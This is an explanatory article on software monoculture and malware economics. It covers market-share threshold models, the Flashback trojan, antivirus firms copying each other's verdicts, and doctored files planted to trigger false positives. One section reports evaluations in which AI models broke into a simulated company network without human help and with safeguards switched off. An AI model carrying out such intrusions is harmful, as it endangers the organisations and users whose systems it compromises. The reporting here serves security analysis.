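O'Donnell assumed that antivirus software stopped 80% of attacks, which puts the threshold at 16.7%, or one sixth. SecurityBrief UK quotes "1/6th of the market" from O'Donnell's article. Andy Greenberg's 2012 Forbes article, which appears on MacSurfer, uses the same equation but defines f as the non-Apple share, so it gives five sixths. A later paper by the economist Daniel Arce describes O'Donnell's Macs as 80% secure. However, if Macs and Windows were both 80% secure, the threshold would be one half, so O'Donnell's figure of one sixth is correct only if Macs are undefended.

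Better defences on Windows make Macs more attractive to attackers, so Mac users were safe partly because Windows was so easy to attack. If p rises to 90%, the threshold falls to 9.1%. (Computerwoche gives O'Donnell's figure for 90% as about 6%, but the equation gives that result only when p is about 94%.)

### The Flashback trojan

The first large outbreak on Macs, Flashback, came in 2012, earlier than O'Donnell's figure implied. It was a trojan, a malicious program disguised as useful software, in this case an Adobe Flash update. Later versions exploited flaws in Java, which lets the same program run on different operating systems. Symantec counted more than 600,000 infected Macs, according to Burt's *Macs, iPhones, iPads Are Now Bigger Targets for Malware, Attackers* (2012), and ;login:'s *Musing* (2012) gives about 700,000.

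The column in ;login: put the Mac's share at about 11%, well short of 16.7%. The 11% was probably an American figure. Scientific American put the share at about 7% worldwide and just over 10% in the United States, so the prediction was further off if the worldwide share is the right measure. The choice of measure had already caused confusion in 2011, when Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* suggested that Macs might be reaching O'Donnell's threshold, citing a count of website visits that gave them between 11.7% and 17.6% in several rich countries.

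O'Donnell's explanation was that antivirus software had become better than he expected. A March 2012 test by AV-Comparatives seems to support him, since even the worst product detected 93.1% of 300,000 samples. Greenberg put 93% into the equation and got a threshold of 6.5%, which Macs had passed on either measure.

With the correction, the outbreak came later than the model predicts, not earlier, because Apple's share had passed 6.5% years before. Engadget's article cites figures from the research firm Gartner that put Macs at 7.4% of computer sales in early 2009. The threshold is also extremely sensitive to the detection rate. The best product in the test detected 99.7% of the samples, and using that rate would lower the threshold to 0.3%. The test also measures something slightly different from the detection rate in the model, because O'Donnell's 80% referred to new variants of malware,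 whereas a test set contains samples that the testers already have.

The assumption that every Windows user has antivirus software matters just as much. If a fifth of them had none, a 93% detection rate would stop only about 74% of attacks overall, and the threshold would rise to about 20%. This one plausible change is enough to overturn the result.

Attackers did not abandon Windows. Kaspersky had counted only about 250 instances of Apple malware by April 2012. One likely reason is the effort of learning a new system, which O'Donnell admitted his model left out. But including that effort raises the model's threshold, which makes Flashback harder to explain.

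A better explanation is that this attack took little work. *OS X Mass Exploitation*, published on Kaspersky's Securelist, calls market share an easy answer, "but not the only one", and points out that Flashback used Java flaws that were already public. Oracle, which owned Java, patched one of them on 15 February 2012. Attackers were exploiting that flaw by 10 March, but Apple did not release its patch until 3 April. For another flaw, anyone could download working exploit code from 30 November 2011, four months before Apple's patch. Because Macs shared Java with other platforms, Flashback's creators could build on work that others had already done.

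Flashback's earnings fit this account. Symantec at first estimated that Flashback might be making up to $10,000 a day from hijacked advertising clicks. According to MacRumors' *Security Firm Symantec Analyzes the Profitability of the OSX.Flashback Botnet* (2012), the firm later lowered its estimate to $14,000 over three weeks, or about 2 cents per infected Mac. $14,000 would not have paid for an expensive exploit.

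### Arce's model of market share

O'Donnell took market shares as given, but users may also avoid a platform that attackers target. In *Malware and Market Share*, Arce (2016) lets both users and hackers choose between two platforms. Users prefer a platform that many others use, unless malware spoils it, and hackers prefer one with many users and weak security. Arce looks for an equilibrium, a division of users and hackers between the platforms at which neither group gains by moving.

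Suppose the first platform has a share s of the users, and attacks on the two platforms succeed with probabilities a and b. Hackers are indifferent when:

as² = b(1 − s)²

which gives:

s/(1 − s) = √(b/a)

The share is squared because it enters the hacker's reward twice, as the chance that a user is on the platform and as the value of capturing that user. If it entered once, the condition would match O'Donnell's.

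The real market is far from the equilibrium, by Arce's own figures. Windows had about 91% of personal computers and Macs 7.5%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For the equation to hold, an attack on a Mac would have to be about 147 times as likely to succeed as one on a Windows machine, but Tikkanen saw no big difference in security between recent versions of the two systems. Something other than security, such as the applications people already owned, must explain most of Windows' lead.

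In Arce's model, better security attracts more attacks because it attracts more users. If both platforms stop 30% of attacks, each gets half the users and half the malware. If one platform then improves to 50%, it ends up with about 54% of the users but about 79% of the malware. Arce derives this result by requiring users to be indifferent between the platforms, and does not test it against data on attacks. This equilibrium also does not exist in O'Donnell's own case, where one platform stops 80% of attacks and the other none, because users would choose the protected platform even if every hacker attacked it.

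### Which losses diversity prevents

Whether diversity helps depends on how much of the population an attacker needs to capture. The earlier example with one, two and three platforms follows a general rule. If there are k equally common platforms, and attackers break each one independently with probability q, then:

- the chance that at least one falls is 1 − (1 − q)^k
- the chance that all fall is q^k
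- the average share of machines lost is q, whatever the number of platforms

If an attacker has an independent 10% chance (q) of breaking each of three platforms, the chance of breaking at least one is 27.1% and the chance of breaking all three is 0.1%. An attacker who needs more than half of all machines must break at least two of the three platforms. The chance of that is 2.8%, compared with 10% if all the machines run one platform.

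A thief may need to compromise only some of an organisation's computers. *Thoughts on Monoculture* (2005) quotes a scenario from Halvar Flake, a researcher who writes exploits, in which an organisation keeps a valuable file on a few randomly chosen computers. With one copy, the thief succeeds with probability 10%, however many platforms the organisation runs. With three copies on three different platforms, the probability rises to 27.1%. The blog post objects that this isn't the situation most people have in mind when they debate monoculture. That objection is fair for worms but not for espionage.

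The formulas leave out the weaker incentive to attack a platform with fewer users. To keep the chance that at least one of three platforms falls at or below 10%, q would have to drop to about 3.5%. Diversity could reduce even the risk of a partial loss, but only if splitting the market cut the chance of a successful attack on each platform by about two thirds. Flashback suggests that a small market share may not deter attackers much when the exploit takes little effort.

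### Geer's back-of-the-envelope calculation

In December 2005, Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, estimated how easily a company could lose all its computers. Let each of y computers have a probability x of infection from outside. The probability that at least one becomes infected is:

1 − (1 − x)^y

Geer assumed that an infection on any one computer would spread through the whole company. A company with 5,000 computers then has a 50% chance of losing them all if each computer's chance of being infected initially is only about 1 in 7,200. For a company with 100,000 computers, the figure is about 1 in 144,000.

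Joe A, a commenter on Schneier's blog, pointed out that the formula treats infections as independent, while in a monoculture they are strongly related. If an exploit fails on one of 5,000 identical machines, it will probably fail on all of them. In the extreme case, where all the machines are infected together or not at all, the chance of any infection is 1 in 7,200 rather than 50%. Geer's method therefore overstates this chance. Without the added assumption about spreading, it would also make a simultaneous infection of all 5,000 machines look practically impossible, even though that is the danger of a monoculture.

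A better calculation separates exposure from vulnerability. Employees may visit infected websites more or less independently, but they share the same software, so the exploit works on all of their machines or none. Suppose each of 5,000 employees has a 1 in 7,200 chance of visiting an infected site, and the exploit has a 10% chance of working on the company's platform. The chance that at least one employee visits an infected site is about 50%, so the chance of losing all 5,000 machines is about 50% × 10%, or 5%.

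Suppose instead that the company divides its machines equally among four platforms, that each platform has an independent 10% chance of being vulnerable, and that infections spread only within a platform. The chance of losing at least one platform rises slightly, to about 6.2%. But the average share of machines lost falls from 5% to about 1.6%, because one careless visit can now infect at most a quarter of the machines. Diversity can therefore reduce the average loss when an infection spreads from a random visit, but it does not in the simpler model, where the attacker reaches every vulnerable machine directly.

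(Geer's article also estimates that attackers controlled 15% of the world's desktops. The inputs, 30,000 new infections a day for 100 days among 200 million computers, give 1.5%.)

### Cheaper exploits

All these models depend on what an exploit costs, and AI is lowering that cost. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The models had to find their own way in, because the institute had not deliberately planted one. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run cost about $50 and took a little over five hours.

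The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that the public versions have. The $168 is also the price of breaking into one network, not the price of an exploit that works on a million machines.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to measuring the latter, because it includes tasks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class. Safeguards on commercial models may not keep this ability scarce for long. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on such tasks, and it has since measured smaller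 gaps.

So far, attackers have not exploited new flaws as fast as people have found them. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the number of flaws recorded that year passed 100,000 in November. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, written for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) found that recorded flaws rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but flaws newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%, to 495. Those 495 were equivalent to 1.4% of the flaws recorded, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, a similar proportion (1.3%).

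Google's figures are less reassuring. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. Google and VulnCheck may be using different periods or definitions. VulnCheck's own data also show that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw is published, so the 2026 figures will grow.

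How widely a product is used still seems to matter to attackers. Garrity found that they exploited flaws in security tools and device-management software faster than most others, and thought this was probably because organisations deploy these products widely and the products have a lot of access. But a third of the exploited flaws were in systems for managing websites, many of them in add-ons for WordPress. An add-on runs on fewer sites than WordPress itself, so some attackers evidently find smaller targets worth the effort.

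If exploits become very cheap, the case for a few different platforms becomes weaker. This inference comes from the models above, not from the AI Security Institute or VulnCheck. In the opening example, four platforms deterred the attacker when an exploit cost $20,000. At $500, the attacker earns almost as much from four platforms as from one. The platforms may also stop failing independently, because an attacker can use the same AI model on all of them. If there is a 10% chance that the model is good enough to break every platform, the attacker has at least a 10% chance of breaking them all, however many there are.

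The inference does not extend to artificial diversity that makes the attacker do new work for every machine. If that work cost even $1 per machine, capturing the million machines in the example would cost $1 million and bring in $50,000. That cost would deter a criminal who wants many low-value machines, but not a spy who wants one valuable machine.

Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws, and Garrity expects this to help them more than it helps attackers. Like attackers, defenders have less work to do on a shared platform, because one repair protects everyone who installs it, while four platforms need four sets of repairs. Making flaws easier to find could therefore make a monoculture easier to defend, provided users install the patches before attackers exploit the flaws.

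## The 2009 and 2010 tests that showed antivirus firms adopting each other's errors

The computers that Slammer infected failed together because they ran the same program. Antivirus products with separate code could also misclassify the same file, because each firm could see its competitors' verdicts and had reasons to adopt them. A German computer magazine demonstrated this in 2009 with one harmless file, and the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky repeated the test in January 2010 with twenty.

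### How one firm's verdict reached the others

The Spanish company Hispasec Sistemas built VirusTotal for its own use and opened it to the public in June 2004. Besides showing users the verdicts, VirusTotal passed files on to antivirus firms. Canto, Dacier and colleagues, in *Large scale malware collection*, set out the rules as they stood in 2008, when VirusTotal ran 36 engines. A firm normally received a file in either of two cases:

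- at least one other engine had flagged the file and the firm's own engine had not
- the firm's own engine had flagged it, but only with a heuristic or a generic pattern

When their own engine had missed a file, some firms took it only if at least N of the K engines had flagged it, or only if every engine in a chosen group had.

Because of these rules, a firm often knew that one or more competitors considered a file malicious before anyone at the firm had opened it. Firms had little time to investigate further. VirusTotal scanned about 120,000 files in September 2006 and almost a million a month by mid-2008, and some firms received as many as 10,000 a day from it. At ten minutes per file, 10,000 files would take more than 200 analysts a full working day. No firm could do that by hand, so they automated much of the work.

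A detection on VirusTotal was also weaker evidence than it appeared to be. Canto and colleagues explain that VirusTotal ran command-line versions of the engines. They add that some vendors chose settings for these versions that caught more malware than their desktop products but raised many more false alarms. VirusTotal (2007) nevertheless described its service to antivirus firms as "forwarding them the malware they failed to detect", which assumes that the other engines were right.

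Waiting for several engines to agree protects a firm from a competitor's isolated mistake only if the engines reach their verdicts independently. If one firm adds a detection as soon as a single competitor flags a file, a second waits for two competitors, and a third waits for three, one false detection spreads to all of them in turn. The third firm sees three engines agree, although two of them copied the detection. The N-of-K rule determined only which files a firm received, so errors could spread this way only where firms added detections without checking the files.

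Panda Security, a Spanish antivirus firm, described a large case of this kind before either test. Fenomen Games distributed its games through small download programs, and Panda had collected more than 200,000 different versions of them. The programs were compressed, and each one connected to the internet, fetched a file, ran it and exited. Much malware behaves the same way, so heuristics flagged them. But some engines also had signatures for them, and a signature traditionally meant that the file was known malware. Between four and almost twenty engines flagged most of the versions that Panda checked, and one engine flagged 137,465 of them.

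Panda attributed the copied errors to automated systems that created signatures for files a few other engines had flagged, even if those engines had only used heuristics. A file that one firm merely suspected could therefore be labelled as known malware by another. The mislabelled files then entered the collections that antivirus laboratories exchanged, and testers received the same collections.

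### Why a correct verdict could lower a firm's score

Magazines ranked antivirus products by the share of a set of malicious files that each one flagged, and they preferred large sets. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test February 2010* (2010) compared 20 products on 1,224,732 samples without running any of the samples. Kaspersky's virus analyst Magnus Kalkuhl wrote in Securelist's *On the way to better testing* that most testers could verify only part of such a set. They classified the rest by where the files came from and whether other engines flagged them, so a firm that correctly did not flag a clean file in the set looked worse than the firms that did.

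Small sets had the same problem if testers relied on scanners' verdicts to validate samples. ESET, a Slovak competitor of Kaspersky, complained on its blog WeLiveSecurity about a test whose organisers had "validated" each sample by checking that four or more scanners flagged it.

*AV Testing Exposed*, a 2010 ESET paper by Košinár, Malcho and colleagues, reported that often more than 10% of the files in test collections were unsuitable. Canto and colleagues found a higher share in samples from honeypots, machines that researchers set up to attract attacks. Of 4,119 distinct files, 1,045 were corrupted, mainly because the download had broken off. Most engines flagged many of these files anyway, while a few flagged almost none. Canto and colleagues thought neither group was clearly wrong, since broken malware can do no harm but was still meant to be malware.

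An invented test of 10,000 files, of which 1,000 are harmless or broken, shows how much this could matter:

| | Firm that checks files | Firm that copies verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Real malware flagged | 8,730 of 9,000 (97%) | 8,550 of 9,000 (95%) |
| Harmless or broken files flagged | 0 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Score in the test | 87.3% | 95.5% |

The firm that checks its files protects customers better but finishes eight points behind. It could ask the tester to remove the bad files, but it would have to justify each removal. Košinár and colleagues called this a "presumption of guilt" and complained that it took up more and more of their analysts' time. A separate test on clean files would expose the copying firm, but only if the tester knew which files were clean.

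Antivirus firms faced pressure from complaints as well as tests. In a comment on Panda Security's blog, a former ESET employee recalled that Kaspersky had once labelled UPACK, a harmless compression tool, as the Skynet worm. He wrote that every vendor did the same within a day or two, and that people then shouted at ESET for not detecting it.

### The German magazine's file

In 2009 a German magazine created a clean file and asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it. The magazine then uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 of the site's scanners flagged it. That was roughly half of them, since VirusTotal had 36 engines in 2008 and 43 by July 2011. After the result was presented at a security conference in October 2009, representatives of several antivirus firms agreed that the industry should find a solution.

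The result is striking but hard to interpret because it covers one file over several months. Kaspersky's account does not mention a comparison file without the false detection, which would have shown how many engines might have flagged such a file anyway. Engines also became more likely to flag the file for some other reason as the months passed.

### Kaspersky's twenty files

Kaspersky's own test was closer to an experiment. The firm created 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal repeatedly over the next few days. After ten days, other firms were flagging all ten files that had false detections, up to 14 of them per file. Kalkuhl presented the result to journalists in Moscow in January 2010 and gave them the files so they could repeat the scans.

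Later press accounts differ on who made the files and how many there were. In a 2015 story on former employees' allegations that Kaspersky had sabotaged its rivals, which the firm denied, Reuters reported that Kaspersky had made ten files. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) attributed the ten files to the German magazine, apparently merging the two tests. Kaspersky's post, the earliest and most direct account, gives the number as 20, as does a statement from the firm in *Kaspersky Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Trip Up Competitors*.

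The other ten files are a control, because Kaspersky made and uploaded them in the same way but planted no detection for them. If nobody had flagged any of them, the planted detections would almost certainly have caused the flags on the first ten. If Kaspersky had chosen at random which ten files to plant detections for, chance alone would put all ten flagged files in that group only once in 184,756 times. But Kaspersky did not report whether any of the control files were flagged, or how it assigned files to the two groups.

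Without that result, some of the flags could have other explanations. Kalkuhl conceded that aggressive heuristics had probably caused some of them, though he thought multiscanner results had "obviously influenced" others. Some firms also built their products on engines or signatures licensed from competitors. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2017* (2017) mentions that signatures may reach such products after a delay. A firm that licensed Kaspersky's engine could therefore have started flagging the ten files a few days after Kaspersky without looking at VirusTotal. The firms would still share the error, but because of licensing rather than label copying.

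*Is your antivirus catching fresh threats* (Acohido, 2025) describes a much later test that shows how useful a control can be. Eddy Willems, a security specialist, took malware that a product called Ultra AV already detected and changed a single byte in each copy, after which the product no longer recognised it. He uploaded five of the altered files to VirusTotal and kept the others on his test machine as the control. Ultra AV flagged three of the uploaded files on the fourth day and the other two on the fifth, but none of those he had kept back. The test shows that the product depended on VirusTotal, or on something that followed from the upload. It does not show that Ultra AV would have copied an error, because the files were real malware and its new verdicts were correct.

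### ESET's objections

ESET's researchers replied to Kaspersky in early February 2010. They pointed out that ESET had not flagged the files, and they thought the headline number of 14 firms was misleading. Several of the firms had flagged only one or two of the ten files. At least one had marked all ten as "suspicious", not malicious, and only in its online scanner. ESET considered this defensible as a temporary measure.

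They also objected to treating a VirusTotal report as a firm's final judgment. A firm might flag a file because of its source and withdraw the flag after an analyst had examined the file, so the result depends on the day of the scan. It also depends on the settings, since an engine configured for a mail gateway may flag files that the same firm's desktop product would not.

These objections reduce the amount of copying that the test can establish, but a firm that copied one file in ten still adopted an error. ESET's point about timing partly supports Kaspersky, because other firms can copy a temporary flag before the first firm removes it, and a mistake that lasts a day in one product may then last much longer in the others.

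ESET's most interesting objection was that Kaspersky might be partly to blame for some later false detections. The journalist Larry Seltzer had compiled a "hello world" program, which only prints a greeting, with the compiler and settings that Kaspersky had used, and at least two antivirus products flagged it. ESET wondered whether the makers of these products had responded to Kaspersky's files by adding a heuristic that treated everything from that compiler as suspicious.

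If ESET was right, the planted errors had spread from ten files to a whole class of harmless programs. Engines might then have flagged the other ten files too, which would have spoiled the control. But the two products may just as well have been flagging that compiler's output before the experiment, in which case some of the flags on Kaspersky's ten files had nothing to do with the planted detections. Scanning the greeting program before the experiment would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

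ESET also criticised Kaspersky for taking the files straight to the press, which was bound to prefer a story about "who copies from whom". Kalkuhl had foreseen that risk and wrote that the aim was not to discredit anyone. He also admitted that one could find cases where multiscanner results had influenced Kaspersky's own detections.

### Whether to blame the tests or the lack of checking

Kalkuhl called copying a symptom and blamed static tests, in which testers scan a large collection of files without running them. He wanted magazines to pay instead for dynamic tests, in which testers run fewer, recent samples and record whether any part of the antivirus product stops them. Magazines usually preferred static tests, he wrote, because they were cheaper and a million samples sounded impressive.

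ESET replied that the problem was a lack of validation. If a tester runs a harmless file and a product rightly leaves it alone, an unvalidated dynamic test will record a miss, just as a static one would. ESET's researchers thought that a good static test was better than a bad dynamic one, and that few testers were yet doing dynamic testing well.

ESET had the stronger argument about what makes a score wrong, but Kalkuhl's remedy had a practical advantage because a small set of samples is far easier to check. At ten minutes a file, one person working full time would need more than 90 years to validate a million samples and about a month to validate a thousand.

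Neither argument fully explains why firms copied. Better tests would remove one reason, but a firm with 10,000 new files a day would still save a great deal of labour by trusting its competitors. Kurt Wismer, commenting on KrebsOnSecurity in 2015, defended this as a sensible division of labour. Of all the files that a firm receives, he argued, those that a trusted competitor has already classified are the least likely to be harmless, and checking them again duplicates work. Other readers answered that customers expect their vendor to verify what it blocks. (Boris Sharov, the head of Dr.Web, whose firm had run a similar test, called copying unacceptable for that reason.)

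Wismer's argument is reasonable if the aim is to protect as many people as possible from new malware quickly. It works less well for a customer who buys two products for a second opinion. Firms could help such a customer by dividing the work openly and recording, with each verdict they share, who examined the file and how.

Kalkuhl and David Harley of ESET soon ended the public dispute with a joint statement, published as Securelist's *Cascading false positives*. A reporter from The Register had contacted both of them, and they found that they agreed on the main points. They combined the two firms' remedies by recommending dynamic tests on small, properly validated sample sets. They also wrote that VirusTotal was not at fault, because Hispasec had never endorsed it as a substitute for comparative tests or for checking samples, and that multiscanners were valuable to people who understood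 them. They chose not to keep debating the details, so they did not settle how many of the flags in Kaspersky's test came from copying.

A year later, Harley and Julio Canto of Hispasec pointed out in *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning* (2011) that a tester who submits files to VirusTotal and then uses its verdicts to decide which are malicious is using the same evidence twice. Under that method, the firms most likely to raise false alarms are also the most likely to score well. They still thought that a file that several scanners flagged as known malware was probably malicious, but warned that the industry had had problems with "cascaded false positives".

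### Panda's harmless test file

Within months of its demonstration, Kaspersky apparently became the source of a false positive that spread across the industry. In March 2010, Panda Security published a harmless program that let customers check their connection to its online scanning service. Panda had set its servers to flag the file so that customers would see a response. It then recorded how other engines on VirusTotal classified the file.

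| Date in 2010 | Engine | Name given to the file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Panda | Trj/CI.A |
| 11 March | Symantec | Suspicious.Insight |
| 20 March | Kaspersky | Backdoor.Win32.Bredolab.djl |
| 26 March | Fortinet | W32/Bredolab.DJL!tr.bdr |
| 5 April | Ikarus | Trojan.Win32.Bredolab |
| 12 April | CAT-QuickHeal | Backdoor.Bredolab.djl |
| 14 May | PCTools | Backdoor.Bredolab |

These are seven entries from Panda's log. Symantec flagged the file only because it was uncommon, but Kaspersky had a signature that identified it as Bredolab, an unrelated malware family. By mid-May another 22 engines had flagged it, 14 of them under some version of the name Bredolab.

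The names make copying much more plausible here than in Kaspersky's experiment. Antivirus firms name malware independently, and Canto and colleagues found that one vendor could use five different names for files that another gave a single name. Two firms that analysed Panda's file themselves would have been unlikely to choose the same wrong family, let alone the same three-letter suffix. The dates also show the order in which the engines followed, but not which competitor each firm had copied.

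The 22 entries seem to have come from at most 17 separate sources. Three belonged to McAfee products and two to Trend Micro's. Two other pairs appear to have shared an engine, since each pair flagged the file on the same day under essentially the same name.

Panda accepted that firms could understandably complain when others copied their signatures, but wrote that those firms should also take care not to start such "false positive rumors". Kaspersky had withdrawn its signature by 3 June. When a reader of Panda's blog scanned the file again on 18 June, 18 engines still flagged it.

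## From copied labels to planted ones: antivirus firms after 2010

Panda's test file did little damage because it served only to check a connection, and nobody relied on Kaspersky's twenty files. In 2012 and 2013, however, somebody sent antivirus firms altered copies of widely used programs, and several products then flagged the genuine programs as malware. This was label poisoning, which means deliberately planting false verdicts, or items designed to trigger them, so that others copy the error.

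### Dr.Web's modified files

Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, had also tested whether its rivals copied each other. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, described the test to KrebsOnSecurity in 2015, saying it had taken place more than three years earlier. Dr.Web sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory, explained that they were harmless, and asked for the results from the laboratory's scanners. Seven products flagged the files at first, and half of the products did a week later. Unlike Kaspersky, which planted detections, Dr.Web never flagged its test files.

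The first seven verdicts were probably not copied, because the modified files were new, and heuristics may have reacted to the modifications. The increase over the following week is better evidence of copying. Sharov did not give the total number of products, but VirusTotal had 43 engines in mid-2011, and half of that would be about 20. The number of engines making an ordinary mistake, which nobody had planted, may therefore have roughly tripled in a week. But the test covered two files, Sharov was recalling it years later, and he mentioned no control files to show how many engines might have come to flag the files without copying.

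Sharov said that a firm that analysed every file itself would never be fooled like this. That is plausible for clean files like Dr.Web's, but the files that arrived in 2012 and 2013 also fooled firms that did their own analysis, because somebody had planted suspicious material in them for the analysis to find.

### Doctored copies of common programs

In November 2012, Kaspersky's products flagged three legitimate programs: the client for the Steam gaming platform, a games program from the Russian company Mail.ru, and the QQ client from the Chinese company Tencent. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), the firm's co-founder, explained how this happened in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*. For several months, VirusTotal and other exchanges had been passing the firm slightly modified copies of these programs, to which somebody had added malicious code. The firm stored several dozen of them as malware.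 When the programs' owners released new versions, these were so similar to the stored files that the firm's system flagged them too.

Microsoft had the same trouble on 7 March 2013, when its antivirus software wrongly flagged an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson program and a small utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, write that Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours. They trace the errors to hundreds of clean files that had been doctored to include fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors used to recognise malware. The files had reached Microsoft's automated systems the day before.

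*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), a set of slides for a conference that October, reported about 300 such files between 6 March and 12 April. From late April, about 2,000 more files followed, which were junk rather than altered programs, and one of them nearly caused another false positive. None of these files had ever been on a customer's computer. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the sender was probing for weaknesses, first in the automation and then in the signatures, and warned that a deliberate attack on a chosen program could come next.

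Other firms gave Reuters similar accounts. Avast found a large range of doctored network drivers, duplicated for different language versions. AVG's former chief technology officer, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, recalled about four waves of bad samples a year for about four years, the last at the beginning of 2013. Microsoft was still receiving doctored files that October, so either the sender had stopped targeting AVG or there was more than one sender.

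### How one firm's verdict became another firm's false positive

A doctored file is a legitimate program with a small suspicious addition. When an automated system judges the file malicious, it has to produce a signature for it. A signature taken from the addition matches only doctored copies, but one taken from the rest of the file also matches the genuine program. If the addition made up 1% of the file and the system chose a sequence of bytes at random, it would choose one from the legitimate program 99% of the time.

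Antivirus firms knew of this danger and checked new signatures against large collections of clean files before releasing them. This check works only for programs already in the collection, so it could not cover unreleased versions. That may be why Kaspersky's false positives began when the updates came out.

The error could then spread if a second firm received the doctored file and made the same mistake, or if it copied the first firm's signature without examining the file. Batchelder and Jia recorded both. Many vendors passed the files on and created signatures for them, and one of Microsoft's partners had a false positive from a copied signature. Because the file contained fragments of detection patterns, several engines recognised their own patterns and flagged it, so a firm that gave weight to competitors' verdicts saw what looked like independent confirmation.

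For an attacker, this resembles an exploit that works on many machines. Deceiving one trusted firm also affects the customers of every firm that follows its verdicts, with no extra work. According to Reuters' sources, smaller companies often followed Microsoft's detections, so an error by Microsoft could spread widely.

Doctored files also reached antivirus testers. Two turned up in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, a German laboratory. Vendors had given the files to sample-collection services, which passed them on to testers, who trusted the vendors as a source. A product that correctly left the two files alone would have lost marks, as products had over harmless files in older test sets.

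### The accusation against Kaspersky

On 14 August 2015, Reuters published *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), in which two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky of planting such files. They said the firm had assigned researchers, for weeks or months at a time, to work out how to make competitors' software flag good files as malicious. The alleged campaign lasted more than ten years, peaked between 2009 and 2013, and targeted companies including Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The former employees also said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller rivals that he felt were copying his products.

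Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said that its only experiment was the one in 2010, which used harmless files. Eugene Kaspersky called the story "complete nonsense" and pointed out that his company had been among the victims in 2012.

Two weeks later, Reuters described emails from 2009, apparently by Eugene Kaspersky, about using false positives against AVG. One of them referred to an earlier success against a Chinese competitor, but the emails gave no details of the method. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails "may not be legitimate". If they are genuine, they describe a past act against the Chinese competitor but only an intention to act against AVG. Reuters noted that they did not confirm an attack on AVG.

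The charge was not proved. The two former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer files. The firm's claim to have been a victim is also hard to check, because it declined to give Reuters copies of the samples. In ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations*, Jane McCallion found no proof either way but doubted the story.

Later mentions of the accusation add no evidence. A US intelligence memo, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs*, lists accusations of unethical business practices but attributes them to the international media. A 2016 Reuters article, republished by Firstpost as *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data*, mentions a victim of copying "resorting to sabotage in retaliation" but omits the denial.

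### What the firms changed

Leading antivirus vendors met privately at a conference in Berlin in October 2013 to compare what they knew. McCallion called the meeting "quite effective", but Eugene Kaspersky recalled no breakthrough. He said the participants exchanged information and discussed theories, including that another antivirus vendor was responsible. Kaspersky's account is more direct, since his company took part.

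Changes inside each firm probably mattered more. Microsoft began to detect doctored clean files automatically and used only narrow signatures for them. It also tightened its sample-exchange rules to require firms to state where the files they passed on came from. Its automated rules stopped giving credit for detections, presumably those of other vendors. Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit, because the underlying weakness was that "our systems were based on trust".

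Evidence that these changes worked comes mostly from the firms. Security executives told Reuters in 2015, without giving figures, that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted a competitor's verdict so readily. Ben-Itzhak said the waves of bad samples stopped after AVG installed filters and improved its engine. Filters do not prevent anyone from sending files, so the sender may have given up because the files no longer worked, or for some unrelated reason.

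### Lists of clean files

Firms could also share information about which files were harmless. In February 2015 VirusTotal began asking software developers for their catalogues of legitimate files. When an antivirus engine flagged a listed file, VirusTotal left that verdict out of the count in its report and alerted the engine's vendor. It also tagged listed files when it passed them to antivirus firms, to prevent what it called a "snowball effect" (quoted in Help Net Security's *VirusTotal sets up huge AV whitelist to minimize false positives*). In the first week, when Microsoft was the only participant, VirusTotal (2015) counted more than 6,000 corrected false positives. Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) mentions a similar project, the Clean file Metadata eXchange.

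The tags interrupt copying at the right point, because a firm learns that a competitor's verdict is wrong when it receives the file. But a list helps only with files that developers have submitted, so a new release is exposed until its developer submits it. A shared list also creates a new common-mode failure, because if a malicious file gets onto it, every firm that trusts the list may let that file through.

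### VirusTotal's 2016 rule

VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (4 May 2016) announced that a scanning company could receive other engines' results only if it added its own scanner to the public site. New scanners also needed a certification or an independent review. VirusTotal repeated an existing rule that vendors should not copy each other's signatures "without any other scrutinizing on their side".

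The older antivirus companies had pressed for the change because some newer ones used their verdicts without contributing any. Executives on both sides told Reuters that some companies relied completely on the database. Andreas Marx, head of AV-Test, predicted that companies that lost access would get lower detection scores, and analysts expected some products to flag more legitimate software in the short term. SentinelOne acknowledged that VirusTotal had cut it off against its will, and replaced the feed with another. Cylance had given up access two weeks earlier and said it had not suffered. Palo Alto Networks (2016) also reported no effect on its customers and said it would keep receiving all the files.

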